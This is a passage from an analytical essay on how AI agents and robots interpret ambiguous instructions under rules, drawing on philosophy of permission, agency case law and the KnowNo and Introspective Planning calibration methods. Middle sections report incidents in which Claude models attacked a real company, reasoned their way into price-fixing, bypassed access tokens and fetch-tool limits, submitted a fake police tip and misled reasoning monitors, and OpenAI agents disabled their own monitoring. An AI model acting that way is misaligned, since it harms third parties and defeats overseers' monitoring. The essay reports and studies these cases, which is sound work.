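**An agent can ask a question that moves the task forward.** People who are unsure what they heard often do this. In *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, Skantze had human operators work from a speech recognizer's unreliable output. When they hadn't understood, they tended not to admit it and instead asked questions about the task that tested their guess about the situation. An agent might ask "Are you trying to free space on the main server?" if only June is stored there. A yes would support its reading and tell it whether moving the backup elsewhere would be enough. But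 it would be weaker evidence than a yes to "Do you mean June?", since she might want to free space but mean March, wrongly believing it is on that server.

The agent can ask about June and meanwhile do the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer, such as clearing temporary files or checking how much space each backup uses. The question then delays only the deletion, which makes q smaller. The agent should avoid work that it would have to redo if she said no. It could also ask about several uncertain points together, as Nuance recommends, provided that none of them holds up the rest of the job and that the one about a permanent deletion doesn't get lost among the others.

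## What if the agent is wrong about the candidates or the rules?

Comparing the downsides of acting and asking only helps if June is the one old backup that the agent may delete. The agent works this out from a list of backups and a record of the rules, and either may be wrong. Even if both are right, the administrator may have wanted March deleted, or she may have the power to lift the hold.

### A backup that isn't on the list

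Suppose there is a third old backup, from January, on a server in an office the company has closed. It isn't under a hold. The administrator has just seen the bill for that server and wants the January backup deleted. The agent has no access to the server, so it finds only the March and June backups, rules out March and deletes June.

Jackson and Williams's robot could make the same mistake with a vase it can't see. Its candidates come from software components that each track certain things, such as the objects the robot has seen. The robot may assume that an unknown object exists when a description fits nothing it knows, but "the vase" already fits two vases, so it has no reason to suppose there is a third.

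An agent that sees less may be more willing to act. If it saw all three backups, it would find two that it is allowed to delete, and would ask. If it sees only March and June, it deletes June and says what it assumed. If it sees only June, it doesn't notice any ambiguity and might delete June without comment.

The administrator's wording can be a sign that the agent's list of candidates is incomplete. "The old backup" suggests she thinks only one backup could be meant, but the agent has found two. She may have excluded March because of the hold, or she may be thinking of a backup the agent hasn't found. The agent can check its list against another record, such as the backup schedule. If the schedule includes a January backup, June may not be the only permitted candidate.

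Something similar went wrong in a security test that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described in September 2026. The test gave Claude Opus 4.7 a fictional company as its target, but a real company had a similar name. A configuration mistake gave the model some internet access, which it wasn't supposed to have. It recognized that the company it had found was real, yet assumed that the exercise covered it because the name matched and the model could reach it. It almost never questioned this assumption, and it attacked the real company. The model took its ability to reach the company as a sign that the attack was intended and permitted, when it showed only that an attack was feasible.

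### Rules that are out of date or misread

The agent may also have a complete list of backups but the wrong rules. In each case below, its records show a hold on March and none on June, so it deletes June.

| What the records have wrong | What the agent should have done | Result of deleting June |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyers lifted the hold on March yesterday. | Asked which backup she meant | It may have deleted the wrong backup, but it broke no rule. |
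| The lawyers put June under a hold this morning as well. | Refused | It destroyed evidence. |
| The hold is on June, and somebody entered the wrong month. | Taken her to mean March | It destroyed evidence and left the backup that it was allowed to delete. |

If the agent says that March is under a hold, the administrator may be able to correct the first or third mistake. She can't correct the second if she hasn't heard about the new hold either. Asking her to confirm wouldn't help then, because she would say yes to June and the agent would still destroy evidence. The agent needs to check with the lawyers, or at least look at the register again right before deleting anything.

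A record can be current and still cover too little. In Jackson and Williams's demonstration, the rule about the fragile vase forbids getting "object3", the software's label for that vase, and doesn't mention fragility. If somebody put a second fragile vase on the table, it would have a different label, and the rules would let the robot pick it up. Similarly, the lawyers' notice might cover all records of a sales project, but somebody might enter it in the register as "March backup" without realizing that the June backup contains some of the same records.

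### Wanting the forbidden thing

Suppose a former customer has asked the company to erase her records, which are in the March backup. The administrator hasn't heard about the hold and tells the agent to delete the old backup, so the agent deletes the June backup. If the administrator misses the agent's explanation, she will wrongly tell the customer that the records are gone, and the company will also have lost the June backup. The agent would have done better to refuse and explain why, because the administrator could then have taken the problem to the lawyers.

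The robot can make this kind of mistake too. Someone might say "Get the vase" because the fragile vase is about to slide off the table. The robot brings the plastic one, and the fragile one falls. The rule was presumably meant to protect the fragile vase, but here it stops the robot from saving it.

Both speakers are honest, and neither can use the substitute.

### What the two replies establish

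Jackson and Williams gave two replies about the unseen vase. They said that the robot has already checked the plastic vase against its rules, and that it would have fetched that vase anyway if the fragile one hadn't been there.

If the rules are complete and current and the simulation predicts the effects correctly, the first reply does guarantee that the robot won't do anything forbidden, whatever the speaker meant. But if the rules are wrong, the check gives the wrong answer, and even a sound check doesn't show that the action is harmless. Companies don't usually have a rule to protect each backup that somebody might need. They rely on people not to delete things without being asked, and here the agent is unsure what it was asked to do.

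The second reply compares the robot with one that sees only the plastic vase, but that robot could be wrong too. If the administrator wants January deleted, an agent that sees only June will delete June, and so will one that sees March and June. The designer can fairly say that the rule about sole permitted candidates didn't cause the mistake, but the administrator loses June in both cases.

Neither reply gives the agent reason to think she meant June. The agent still needs evidence about what she knows and wants, as in the earlier model of good faith.

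### When a command changes the rules

Jackson and Williams use the rules to work out what a speaker means. The philosopher David Lewis described the reverse inference, from what a speaker says to what the rules now allow.

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, imagines a master who controls a slave by talking to him. At any moment, the slave may do some things and not others. If the master says something is permissible when it wasn't, the boundary between the permissible and the impermissible moves to make his statement true, "ceteris paribus and within certain limits". Lewis calls this a rule of accommodation and points out that baseball has no such rule. A batter needs four balls to walk to first base, and walking after three doesn't turn the three into four.

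This rule covers statements about permission, such as "you may delete March", but it doesn't directly cover plain commands. Lewis discusses commands in *A problem about permission* (1979). He represents the rules as a set P, which contains every possible course of events in which nobody breaks a rule. If C is the set of courses of events in which the slave does what the master has just commanded, the command shrinks P to P ∩ C, the part of P that is also in C.

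With a hold on March, P contains only courses of events in which March survives. If someone says "delete March", C contains only those in which March is gone. P ∩ C is then empty, so there is no permissible way to obey. Lewis says the master is to blame, because he should have permitted the action before commanding it. The game could include a rule that treats a command to do something forbidden as if a tacit permission came just before it. Lewis leaves this out as a frill, since the master can already get the same result in two steps.

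Suppose the administrator says "delete the old backup". If she means June, P ∩ C isn't empty, and the rules don't have to change. If she means March, it is empty, and the device would lift the hold. Tacit permission therefore can't tell the agent which backup she means, because whether her instruction changes the rules depends on the answer.

Lewis's account of the word "the" doesn't settle it either. He says "the cat" refers to the most salient cat, but sets aside what happens when two are equally salient. The two vases are equally salient, since Jackson and Williams specify that nothing in their scene stands out more than anything else.

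The two approaches lead to different responses to "Destroy the notebook", where the rules forbid every candidate. The robot refuses. A listener who used the labour-saving device would conclude that the speaker had just allowed it to destroy a notebook, and would only need to know which one.

### When is an instruction also a permission?

In Lewis's example, the master is changing his own order. At dawn he told the slave to carry rocks all day, and at noon he wants the slave to do something lighter or more urgent. An administrator can do the same. If she told the agent last week not to touch the March backup until she had checked it, and now says "delete the March backup", she has probably finished checking.

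A legal hold is different because the lawyers imposed it, partly to protect people outside the company. It exists to stop employees like her from deleting evidence, so she can't lift it with an instruction. Lewis's phrase "within certain limits" allows for this exception, though he doesn't say what the limits are.

An agent therefore has good reason to treat an instruction as permission if the speaker has the power to lift the rule, knows that it applies, and clearly means the thing the rule protects. An ambiguous instruction usually doesn't meet the last condition. Suppose the administrator placed the hold on the March backup herself. When she says "delete the old backup", she might be lifting the hold, or she might be relying on it to show that she means the June backup. Because she has the power to lift the hold, it is weaker evidence of what she means than it would be if she didn't.

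The agent should ask her: "You put March under a hold. Do you want to lift it, or did you mean June?" Unlike a question about which computer to destroy, this one doesn't falsely suggest that the agent is willing to break a rule, because she can choose either option.

If the agent guesses instead, wrongly thinking it has permission can be harder to undo than wrongly thinking it doesn't. In Lewis's game, the master can make something permissible again later, but the range of possible futures only shrinks. If the agent wrongly thinks it may not delete March, she can give it permission a minute later, but if it wrongly thinks it may and the deletion is permanent, withdrawing permission won't bring March back. That is a reason to leave March alone when in doubt, but not to delete June, which she couldn't get back either.

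It is also hard to say how far an unspoken permission reaches. In Lewis's main example, a slave has orders to carry rocks every day and to keep away from the master's wine. On Thursday the master permits him not to work on Friday, but this presumably doesn't let him extend the holiday to Saturday or spend it in the wine cellar. Lewis considers five explanations of these limits and concludes that none gives a simple, definite general principle. Yablo's *A Problem about Permission and Possibility* takes up the same question of what else a permission allows.

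One of the five explanations is that the slave should cross out the rule that conflicts with the permission. Lewis objects that the result depends on how the list of rules is written. If it has a separate rule for each day, crossing out Friday's rule works. If it has one rule covering all mornings and another covering all afternoons, the slave would have to cross out both and would get Saturday off too.

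Software has the same problem. Jackson and Williams's robot has one rule that forbids destroying anything. If "Destroy the mug" cancelled that rule, the robot would also be free to destroy the notebooks. Similarly, if an agent has a single rule against deleting anything under a legal hold, an instruction to delete the March file could leave it free to delete every other file on hold. If it has a separate rule for each file, the instruction would cancel only the rule for March. The administrator wouldn't know whether the agent had one rule or many.

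Another explanation relies on the purpose of the rules. The master wants the slave to work hard and not drink his wine, so a holiday doesn't include the wine. Lewis replies that if the slave knew the master's purposes, he wouldn't need commands, and if he didn't know them, he couldn't work out what was permissible. The explanation succeeds only if the slave knows just enough, which Lewis finds hard to believe. But assistants are often in this position. An agent may know that the lawyers want to preserve evidence without knowing which backup the administrator wants to get rid of.

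Inferring permission from instructions would also weaken the rules. If telling the agent to break a rule also lifted the rule, it would only stop the agent from doing things nobody had asked for. Anybody who got into the administrator's account could lift a hold by telling the agent to delete the backup.

Lewis's two steps are safer, because someone with the authority to lift the hold does so before telling the agent to delete March. If the administrator can release a hold in the storage system but hasn't, that is some evidence that she doesn't want March deleted. Lewis's game also allows the slave to remind a forgetful master of the rules. An agent that mentions the hold does the same for the administrator, who can then lift it or leave it in place.

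### Reading the rules to suit the task

An agent that is strongly inclined to finish its task may not judge permission impartially. Under Jackson and Williams's rule, it can carry on only if it finds exactly one permitted candidate. If it finds none, it could read a prohibition narrowly enough to permit one, for example by deciding that a hold on "records" doesn't cover backups. If it finds two, it could read a prohibition broadly enough to rule one out. Told to get "the notebook", it might decide that the red one looks private, which leaves only the green one.

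In its September assessment, Anthropic used "biased reasoning" to mean that a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier called it unethical. In the most serious of the security incidents, Claude Mythos 5 kept saying that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model without the task history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, so the model could evidently read the evidence correctly.

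Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In others, it got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects, and considers them much less severe than the earlier security incidents. Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

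The cases involving a fee or a token show how an agent can confuse feasibility with permission. If it can't open a file without a token, it can treat the missing token as a practical obstacle or as a sign that the owner has decided who may see the file. Jackson and Williams's robot would reject the candidate either way. But an agent that is good at getting around obstacles may find a way to open the file without the token. The candidate then looks feasible, and nothing on the agent's list of rules forbids it. The agent should find out why it lacks access before looking for another way to open the file.

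An ordinary norm may also rule out an action that no explicit restriction blocks. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) that a model running a test on randomly selected websites submitted a made-up tip to one where the public can share information about unsolved killings. Anyone could use the site, so the model's ability to submit the form was no evidence that it should. The police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

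OpenAI has disclosed a related problem. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

These incidents show that models sometimes conclude that an action is permitted when it isn't, but they don't show how often an agent would make that mistake with two old backups. None of the published accounts involves an instruction like "delete the old backup". The security tests asked models to carry out attacks and ran without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated test based on these incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

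A fixed list of forbidden actions, like the one Jackson and Williams used, leaves little room for biased reasoning. But they are also developing robots that follow different norms in different roles, such as waiter and babysitter. Such a robot has to judge which norms apply, and that judgement could be biased.

A company could have a separate program check whether a deletion is permitted. Anthropic found that monitors which read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed its incident, because they accepted its claim that the internet was simulated. A program that checks the agent's decision about June should therefore read the administrator's instruction and the lawyers' notice directly, rather than rely on the agent's explanation of why the notice doesn't apply.

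Making the rules easier to notice may also help. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Mythos 5, however, stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. A company could put the words "legal hold" in the name of the March backup, so that the agent sees them whenever it lists the backups, without having to think of checking a register.

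## Who answers for a wrong reading under the law of agency?

If an agent deletes the June backup when the administrator meant the March one, somebody has to bear the loss. Courts have long had to decide who does when the agent is human. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, called the principal. Brokers and solicitors often act as agents, and so does a bank when it makes a payment for a customer.

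In *Agency Reasoning*, Reynolds and Tan (2018) distinguish the agent's duties to the principal from its power to change her legal position with third parties, for example by making a contract in her name. The agent normally has to take due care, must not knowingly exceed its authority, and may not put its own interests before the principal's. A misread instruction can therefore leave the agent owing the principal compensation, or leave the principal with a contract she didn't want.

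### When a reasonable mistake is excusable

The leading English case is *Ireland v Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in 1872. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to agents in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar at a maximum price. He added that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them get a suitable ship. The agents could buy only about 400 tons at that price, and shipped it. Livingston refused the sugar because he had wanted a single cargo of roughly the full amount, while the agents had thought they could send it in parts. The House of Lords found for the agents because his letter could reasonably be read either way.

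In the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), Lord Leggatt cites the earlier case for the general principle that an agent who acts on an honest and reasonable reading of an instruction doesn't break its contract with the principal.

In *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n* (1935), the Supreme Court of Colorado applied the same principle to a case more like the two backups. A Wyoming savings association was lending $3,000 on a Colorado property, and B. T. Smith's company was its agent there. The owner had unpaid taxes and owed the city for paving and a storm sewer, which she could pay for in instalments. The association sent Smith $551.60, which it said should pay the city improvement taxes in full, and $114.90 for delinquent taxes. Smith cleared the delinquent taxes but paid only the current instalments for the paving and the sewer. The borrower defaulted, and the association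 sued Smith and his company for $427.62 plus interest.

Smith couldn't have paid everything with the money he received. Clearing the delinquent taxes cost $421.72, because Colorado law also required payment of the taxes for later years. The paving and sewer balances were $436.70 when the owner applied for the loan, so the total would have been about $858. Jackson and Williams's robot would have rejected the reading that required paying everything as infeasible.

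Yet the association probably did want Smith to pay everything. The two full balances plus $114.90 come to exactly $551.60, so the association seems to have expected its cheque to cover them all. The court still decided in Smith's favour. It found the instructions ambiguous and his interpretation reasonable, and held that in such a case the principal must bear the loss even if it meant something else.

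Smith had also stated his assumption. He wrote twice that he would pay the assessments falling due by the end of 1931, and the association never corrected him. More than five months passed between the second letter and the cheque. An agent that announces it is deleting June and finishes a second later can't rely on the administrator's silence in the same way.

The court quoted the Restatement of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of American case law, which many courts follow although it isn't a statute. Section 383 protected an agent who acted on "a reasonable but erroneous interpretation" of ambiguous orders. Under section 2.02 of the current version, the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably understands the principal to want when it decides how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning governs. Otherwise,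 the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the principal's instructions, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty.

Under that test, the context includes the legal hold, but also anything else the agent has noticed, such as an earlier conversation about the March backup.

### When the mistake affects somebody else

*Majeed v. Weiss et al*, decided in Ceylon in 1921, arose from a telegram. Samuel Weiss, a London merchant, cabled his agent in India, Gordon Bonas: "Oil holidays. You cable Alim renew." Weiss wanted a seller in Colombo to renew an offer of coconut oil so that he could look for buyers. Bonas forwarded the message to the seller and asked what it meant, then accepted 150 tons on Weiss's behalf. Weiss refused to confirm the purchase, but the seller had already bought the oil and wouldn't cancel.

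Chief Justice Bertram held Weiss to the contract. He conceded that the telegram wasn't really ambiguous, since nothing in it told Bonas to accept an offer. But telegrams are short and leave things out, and he thought Bonas could reasonably have inferred a further instruction. He described this as a logical step beyond *Ireland v Livingston*, and allowed the seller as well as the agent to rely on it.

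This was generous to Bonas, whose own question showed that he hadn't understood the message. He had also asked the wrong person, since the seller guessed correctly that Weiss wanted the offer renewed but couldn't know whether Weiss was ready to buy. Bertram also relied on the fact that Weiss had presented Bonas as his representative and later took delivery of some of the oil. The case is therefore fairly weak support for letting agents fill gaps in their instructions.

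In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the High Court of Australia had already extended the principle to outsiders. A New York paper company required its Sydney agents to submit all contracts for approval. Chief Justice Griffith thought this could mean either that the agents could only pass on offers or that they could make contracts that stood unless the company rejected them. A customer who had relied on the second reading could hold the company to it if it was reasonable. Griffith also thought a jury could find that the company had agreed to a contract if it knew about the contract and didn't object within a reasonable time.

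Suppose the old backups are on tape and the agent hires a firm to shred the June tapes. If the administrator meant the March tapes, her company may still have to pay the firm.

### When the agent has to ask

Livingston's agents had a good excuse for not asking what he meant, because a letter from Mauritius took weeks to reach Liverpool and the price of sugar could change in the meantime.

Lord Leggatt quotes Lord Justice Robert Goff in *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a Court of Appeal case about payment for a cargo of cloves. Goff accepted that agents naturally expect to act on their instructions without further inquiry. But if the ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document" and there is time, he said, it may well be right for the agent to ask the principal first, especially with modern communications, which by then included telephone and telex. His wording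 doesn't require the agent to ask in every such case.

The UK Supreme Court went further and said that a bank breaches its duty of care and acts outside its authority if it carries out a patently ambiguous instruction without trying to clarify it. The customer can then object to the bank taking the money from her account, so the bank bears the loss. If the bank had reasonably overlooked the ambiguity, the loss could fall on the customer.

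Lord Leggatt made this point as a comparison, because the instructions in *Philipp* were clear. Fraudsters had persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The court held that a bank has no duty to question a clear instruction from the customer herself. Barclays had telephoned her before each payment, and each time she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead, but the calls didn't reveal that she was mistaken about where her money was going.

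Judges can disagree about whether a problem is obvious enough to require a question. In a case from the 1920s that Lord Leggatt discusses, a customer named Hilton sent his bank a telegram to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal thought the bank should have realized he might have made a mistake and asked him. The House of Lords didn't doubt that banks have such a duty, but decided this bank hadn't breached it.

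"Delete the old backup" becomes ambiguous when the agent lists the company's backups and finds two old ones. The reason for asking is that the agent can see the problem, so it shouldn't matter whether the problem is in the wording or in the list. Bergson (2026) argues in *Tacking fraud* that a bank generally needs to make inquiries only when something it knows calls for them. The article is about fraud, and Bergson represented Barclays in *Philipp*, but the reasoning also suits an agent that has found only the June backup and so sees no reason to ask.

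None of these cases involved an agent who chose one reading because a rule forbade the other, so they don't settle whether the legal hold makes it unnecessary to ask. A court would probably consider whether the agent had reason to think the administrator knew about the hold.

The software may also need to ask someone other than the administrator, because she is herself acting for the company. The UK Supreme Court held that a customer's agent has no actual authority to defraud the customer. A bank with reasonable grounds to suspect such fraud must check that the customer has authorized the payment. Similarly, if the software has good reason to think the administrator wants to destroy evidence to protect herself, it should go to the company's lawyers, since asking her which backup she means would not help.

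### Mistakes about what the law forbids

A bank doesn't have to break the law for a customer, but a reasonable belief that a payment would be unlawful doesn't normally excuse the bank for refusing it. Lord Leggatt cites a New Zealand case in which Westpac refused a payment because it thought it would be helping somebody commit a breach of trust. There was no evidence of any wrongdoing, so Westpac had no defence, however reasonable its belief.

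A bank can thus be better protected when it is wrong about what a customer means than when it is wrong about what the law forbids. Under Jackson and Williams's rule, an agent's reading of an instruction depends on its view of what is forbidden. If its records still show a hold on March that the lawyers have lifted, it may delete June when the administrator meant March. A court could treat this as a reasonable misreading of her instruction or as an unjustified failure to carry it out. The Westpac case concerned a clear instruction, so it doesn't show which view a court would take.

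### The preference for a lawful meaning

Contract law has a principle that looks more like Jackson and Williams's rule. Under section 203 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981), courts prefer an interpretation that makes all the terms reasonable, lawful and effective. Suppose a contract requires a storage firm to destroy "the old tapes", and there are two sets, one of them under a legal hold. A court following section 203 would tend to read the phrase as referring to the other set.

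This makes sense for contracts, since both parties presumably wanted an enforceable agreement. But evidence that they meant something else can outweigh this preference.

The court also applies it after the event, when the parties have fallen out and each has a reason to favour the meaning that helps its case. The judge has to decide even if the evidence is poor. An agent that has just received an instruction is in a much better position, because the administrator has no lawsuit to win and can say which backup she wants deleted. Both backups can stay where they are until she answers.

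Courts also reject some interpretations because nobody would have meant them. In another case that Lord Leggatt describes, Sir Harold Reckitt gave his solicitor authority to sign cheques on his account, and told his bank that it applied "without restriction". The solicitor used a cheque from the account to help buy himself a Rolls-Royce. The House of Lords held that the authority did not cover this, since no sensible person would agree to let a solicitor take all his money.

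That is a strong inference about what Reckitt wanted, because hardly anyone wants to be robbed. An honest administrator may not have heard about the hold on the March backup, so the hold supports a much weaker inference.

### What changes when the agent is software

Under the Restatement (Third) definition that Reynolds and Tan quote, agency requires one person to ask another to act for her, and the other to consent. A program isn't a person in law, and the Restatement's commentary treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. *Ireland v Livingston* therefore doesn't directly protect a software agent, which has no money to pay damages anyway. A company that runs its own agent will usually bear the loss from a misreading, unless its contract with the supplier provides otherwise.

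The duty to ask carries over more easily, because a question can prevent the loss. Goff's condition that there must be time to ask is also easier to meet when the administrator is at her keyboard and can answer in seconds. That condition matters again if she is away and the job can't wait.

The protection for reasonable mistakes is a poor guide to what the agent should do. Smith probably misread the savings association, and Bonas certainly misread Weiss, yet the courts held both principals responsible. A judge in such a case has to decide whether the agent's reading was reasonable, and an instruction can have more than one reasonable reading. If two readings are equally plausible, an agent that can't ask could choose the wrong one half the time without ever being at fault.

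## How do robots that plan with language models handle the case?

Robotics researchers have tried to set in advance how often a robot may misread an instruction, whereas courts judge an agent's reading after something has gone wrong. The researchers' robots use a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to turn a request into a plan. Many of these robots have no list of forbidden actions like the one Jackson and Williams wrote, so the model has to infer from its training what the person wants and what would be dangerous.

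*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential method called KnowNo. In the paper's opening example, someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. Only the plastic bowl is safe, because metal can damage the microwave or start a fire. This is the same problem as the two vases, except that nobody has given the robot a rule.

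### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

KnowNo has the language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It then gives the model the list as a lettered multiple-choice question and uses the model's probability for each letter as that option's score.

Ren and colleagues score letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. In a simulation with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help every time when they scored sentences and 79% of the time when they scored letters.

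Language models are often overconfident, so an option with a score of 0.9 may be right much less than 90% of the time. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses unreliable scores to build a set of options with a known chance of including the right one.

The researchers first collect N example situations and label the right option in each. For every example, they calculate 1 minus the score that the model gave the right option, so a high number means that the model did badly. They sort these numbers from lowest to highest and choose ε, the share of failures they will accept. Then q̂ is the number at position

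⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option y whose score f(y) is high enough:

f(y) ≥ 1 − q̂

If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, so if ε is 0.15, q̂ is the 341st number. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) illustrates the method with a q̂ of 0.85, so the robot keeps options scoring at least 0.15. With the invented scores below, it would keep two.

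| Option | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.52 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.31 | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl in the metal bowl | 0.07 | No |
| Put the metal bowl in the plastic bowl | 0.04 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.06 | No |

The robot would therefore ask which bowl to use. If the plastic bowl had scored 0.71 and the metal bowl 0.12, only the plastic bowl would have remained, and the robot would have put it in the microwave without asking.

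### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that

P(the intended option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

With ε at 0.15, the set includes the intended option at least 85% of the time on average across situations like those in the examples. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. If the model is poor, the threshold falls, the sets grow and the robot asks more often.

The probability depends on both the choice of the 400 examples and the new situation, so a robot calibrated on an unlucky sample could do worse than 85%. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate to a stricter target, so that 99% of possible samples would produce a robot that reaches 85%.

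The guarantee applies to the overall rate across requests, not to each instruction or each kind of instruction. Suppose a tenth of all requests involve something unsafe, like the metal bowl. The robot could leave out the right option in all of those and still reach 85% overall if it included the right option in about 94.4% of the rest.

The robot could also be right less than 85% of the time when it acts without asking. If it gets 100 requests, asks about 80 and acts on the other 20, all 15 permitted failures could be among those 20. It would then be wrong on three quarters of the requests it acted on without asking.

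The person also has to answer the robot's questions correctly, the text the model receives has to describe the objects correctly, and the robot has to be physically able to do what it plans. In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo's plans succeeded 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks and asked for help in 67%. Without help, the same model's plans succeeded 62% of the time.

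The new situations also have to resemble the examples. A company that calibrated a robot in kitchens couldn't rely on the 85% in a laboratory, or in a kitchen where people phrase their requests differently.

### Likely intent and permission

KnowNo discards options that the model scores as unlikely to be right, while Jackson and Williams's robot discards options that its rules forbid or that it can't carry out. The two methods can therefore respond differently to the same instruction. In the table below, the scores are again invented, KnowNo's threshold is 0.15, and Jackson and Williams's robot has a rule against putting metal in the microwave. Both bowls are likely enough to count as options for that robot.

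| Plastic bowl's score | Metal bowl's score | KnowNo | Jackson and Williams's robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.10 | Heats the plastic bowl | Heats the plastic bowl and says what it assumed |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | Asks which bowl | Heats the plastic bowl and says what it assumed |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | Heats the metal bowl | Heats the plastic bowl and says what it assumed |

When the metal bowl scores 0.75, both responses are poor. KnowNo may start a fire, and the other robot heats a bowl that the person probably didn't mean. It would be better to tell her that the metal bowl can't go in the microwave.

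KnowNo's scores also mix two judgements. The model may give the metal bowl a low score because the person probably meant the plastic one, or because metal is dangerous in a microwave. The score doesn't distinguish these reasons, so the robot can't use it to explain its choice. Jackson and Williams's algorithm records why it rejected each candidate.

Mixing the judgements does more harm when an unsafe option stays in the set, because the robot then asks "The plastic bowl or the metal bowl?" The question is needless if the robot should use the plastic bowl whatever the answer. It is also misleading in the same way as "Do you mean March or June?", and someone who doesn't know that metal is unsafe in a microwave might choose the metal bowl.

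In Jackson and Williams's system, the goal manager would still refuse at that point. KnowNo has no separate safety check after the answer, so the robot would carry out the person's choice even if it were forbidden. The robots in the earlier Pepper experiments, by contrast, only seemed willing to do something forbidden.

A higher target makes this more likely. To include the right option 95% of the time instead of 85%, KnowNo generally has to lower its threshold, which also lets in more wrong options. A robot set to be more reliable may therefore offer to microwave metal more often.

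### Introspective Planning and the two bowls

Liang and colleagues tried to improve the scores by having the model explain its reasoning first. They gave it 400 example tasks with the valid options marked and had it explain why those options were valid. When a new instruction arrives, the system adds the three most similarly worded examples to the prompt. The model then explains the new case before it chooses.

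One of their examples has a metal bowl, a plastic bowl and a microwave. According to the explanation, the instruction doesn't specify a bowl, but the robot should use the plastic one because microwaves aren't designed for metal.

In the direct version, the model uses the explanation to list the options it considers valid. In the conformal version, it uses the explanation to score the options, then applies a threshold as KnowNo does. Better explanations raise the scores of the right options in the calibration examples, which lowers q̂ and raises the threshold. For example, if q̂ fell from 0.85 to 0.6, the threshold would rise from 0.15 to 0.4, and a metal bowl with a score of 0.31 would no longer qualify.

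To test this, Liang and colleagues built a set of kitchen tasks called Safe Mobile Manipulation. They also put together 200 safety-critical scenarios of three types, which closely match the neighbouring cases in Jackson and Williams's scene.

| Type of scenario | Example | Right response, according to Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous until the robot considers safety | "The bowl", with one metal and one plastic | Use the plastic bowl |
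| Ambiguous even when the robot considers safety | "The bowl", with stainless steel, plastic and ceramic | Ask about the plastic and ceramic bowls |
| Clear but unsafe | "Place a metal bowl in the microwave" | Don't do it |

They counted several kinds of error. A robot over-asks when it asks about an unambiguous task. "The bowl" counts as unambiguous if only one bowl is safe. A robot over-steps when it acts but is wrong or overconfident. The table gives results for the general test set of 200 tasks, which mixes safety cases with ordinary requests. The language model was GPT-4 Turbo, and both conformal methods had a target of 85%.

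| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended option in the set | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Over-asking, as a share of unambiguous tasks | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Over-stepping, as a share of the times the robot acted | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Unsafe option in the set | 7.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Robot ready to do something unsafe without asking | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

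KnowNo came very close to its 85% target, but overstepped in about a third of the cases where it acted. Liang and colleagues' direct version did better on every measure, although it has no statistical guarantee. They regard the gap between it and their conformal version as a limitation that future work should reduce.

The differences were larger in the safety-critical scenarios. KnowNo's set included an unsafe option in 64% of them, compared with 6% for the direct version. KnowNo asked for help in 78% of the scenarios, so it acted without asking in at most 22%. It must therefore have offered the person an unsafe option in at least 42% of the scenarios, which is more than half of those in which it asked.

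Liang and colleagues don't give separate results for the three types of scenario, so the rates for the metal and plastic bowls are unknown. The direct version found exactly the right set of options in 90% of the safety-critical scenarios and asked in 72%. At least 62% of the scenarios must therefore have had several right answers, leaving at most 38% for the two-bowl cases and the clear but unsafe instructions together. A method could succeed in 90% of all the scenarios and still make many errors about the two bowls.

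Another problem is that the researchers labeled the safe bowl as the right answer, so a robot that assumes people want the safe option scores well by definition. The results show that explanations help a model apply this assumption, but they don't show how often real users mean the plastic bowl. Ren and colleagues, who introduced the example, said the robot should ask which bowl to use, but Liang and colleagues would count that question as an error.

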